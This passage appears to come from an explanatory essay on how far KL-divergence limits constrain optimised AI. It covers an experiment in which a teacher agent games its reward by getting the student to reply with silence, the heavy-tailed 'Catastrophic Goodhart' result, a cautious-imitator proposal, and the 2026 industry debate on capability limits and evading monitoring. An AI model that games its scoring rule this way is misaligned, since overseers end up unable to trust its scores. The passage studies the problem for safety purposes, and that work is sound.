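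The agent started from Mixtral's probabilities, and the researchers limited how far it could move from them. At first they used a fixed penalty per token, as developers usually do, but couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They then built a hard limit into the agent of 10 or 20 nats in total for the whole conversation.

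With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. Empty replies use few tokens, so the pair could fit many into one conversation, and the teacher even switched from double to single line spacing to fit more. The teacher used most of its allowance in the first few turns, and staying silent after that used almost none. With 10 nats, it used nearly all its allowance trying to keep the student silent and only partly succeeded.

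Another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it favoured the teacher with less optimization.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

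The researchers also doubled the length of the conversation while keeping the limit on total divergence the same, which halved the divergence per token. Compared with the shorter conversations, empty replies were about equally frequent with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when divergence per token is low, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total.

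They argue that the silence came from the imitator rather than the people it copied. An allowance of 10 nats can make a behaviour about 22,000 times as likely, and they find it implausible that one teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, though they didn't measure this. The web contains blank templates and badly copied transcripts, so some of Mixtral's tendency to predict silence may come from real text. Repetition loops probably contributed too, especially because Mixtral wrote the student's replies at a temperature of 0.05.

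The experiment also tests only part of the theory. According to the theorem, policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, and a good imitator is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour. Silence is simple, and the agent did exploit the imitator's slowness to rule it out. But silence isn't simple because it maximizes reward. It happened to suit this scoring rule, so the experiment doesn't test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. In the theorem, a new event triggers the change in behaviour, but none did here. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, and the researchers discarded one of the four because it hadn't learned to earn much reward.

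Still, the demonstration matters for ordinary practice because a small, weak agent under a strict limit found an easy way to make a model worse, even though nobody had designed the setup to cause this.

### An imitator that rules things out

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with the cautious imitator that asks for help. Because it takes the lowest probability among its candidate models, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, provided that one of the candidates matches the demonstrator. Moving away from it therefore costs at least as much as moving away from the demonstrator:

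KL(agent‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖demonstrator)

Any agent within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never delete the backups, the cautious imitator gives that act zero probability, so no agent with a finite allowance can delete them. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as one from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

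Even in theory, the fix protects completely only against things the demonstrators never do. For things they do rarely, it has the same weakness as any KL limit. If one demonstrator in a million would delete the backups, an agent with a KL limit of 10 nats may still delete them most of the time. A quantilizer built on the cautious imitator would protect better against such rare actions, because its cap would apply to the demonstrator's own probabilities.

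When the candidate models disagree, the cautious imitator gives little probability to anything, and the agent may have no permitted action left. The agent must then be able to decline to act and ask a person, for as long as it keeps meeting new situations. The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Training several models and taking the lowest probability is an obvious approximation, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all be wrong in the same way.

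Some readers of the paper objected to the goal itself. One wrote that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. A person can sensibly reward a chess win or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps towards it, so judgements of results may extend further than examples of behaviour. Another reader replied that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The first reader seems right about chess, where the rules define a win exactly. In less clearly defined cases, accepting that reader's argument would mean giving up the protection just where scores are least reliable. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method limits how far an agent can exceed people, and aim for "decently superhuman" performance rather than the best possible.

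### When the score's errors have heavy tails

The argument about imitators applies regardless of the errors in the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) takes the base model as given and examines those errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

They write the proxy score as true value plus error. A quantity has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as with the sizes of financial gains and losses. A bell curve has a light tail. With a heavy tail, a model can reach any average proxy score at almost no cost in KL divergence. It takes all the outputs that score above some high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. The average score then rises by about c, while the divergence is roughly

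(c/t) × log( (c/t) / P(score > t) )

Suppose the chance that a base model's output scores above t is 1/t³. A new model can raise the average score by about 1 by giving scores above 1,000 a probability of one in 1,000, which puts it at a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats from the base model. If it instead gives scores above a million a probability of one in a million, the divergence falls to about 0.00003 nats. If the base model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 1 through scores above 10 requires a divergence of about 5 nats, while shifting the whole curve up by 1 requires only 0.5.

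If heavy-tailed errors produced those enormous scores, the proxy rises sharply while the true value stays where it was. "Catastrophic" here means only that the model ends up no better than its base, not that it is necessarily worse. The theorem assumes that true value has a light tail, so it leaves out rare disasters, which the earlier calculation covers.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, average true value instead grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Both results also hold for a system that conditions on a high score. When true value and error are both light-tailed, a very high score usually contains a good deal of each, whereas a heavy-tailed error can produce such a score by itself.

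Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked like bell curves, though one of the tests on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was very improbable under the base model. Producing it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the base model and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

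The heavy-tail problem doesn't seem to affect these reward models, at least as far as the search could reach, but a KL penalty still doesn't protect them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured quality falling under heavy optimization, which wouldn't happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there depend on true value. They give the example of a scorer that is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large, unbiased errors about mediocre ones. Its highest scores all go to mediocre answers, so the more a system selects for high scores, the closer its average quality gets to mediocre.

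One remedy is to cap the score, which removes the heavy tail. This works for a game, but a trading program whose reward is capped for both gains and losses gets the same penalty for a loss at the cap as for one ten times larger.

### Limiting the predictor instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. No laboratory would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes perplexity as the shared metric. The proposal restricts how good the predictor may become, while a KL penalty or a quantilizer restricts how far later training or selection may move it.

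Kaplan, of Anthropic, welcomed the idea in December and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks. One is that loss doesn't reflect the capability that reinforcement learning adds. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan's evidence includes GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks laboratories could easily evade the limit by changing their training in ways that raise the measured loss without making the model weaker.

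The third drawback is the most relevant to tail-seeking pressure. If laboratories can't improve the predictor, they have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan is criticising a proposal from OpenAI, a rival, but the criticism is more credible because Kaplan is also admitting a problem with Anthropic's own training. Lorica highlights another of Anthropic's points, that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

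Pachocki's proposal also mentions measurements other than loss, so his position and Kaplan's are closer than they first appear. Kaplan would add how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. None of these measures how far a finished model has moved from its base, and a limit on that distance would complement a limit on the predictor. The total KL divergence would be the easiest figure to report, but a model could stay under a limit of 10 nats and still do, three times out of four, something that its base model does once in a million.
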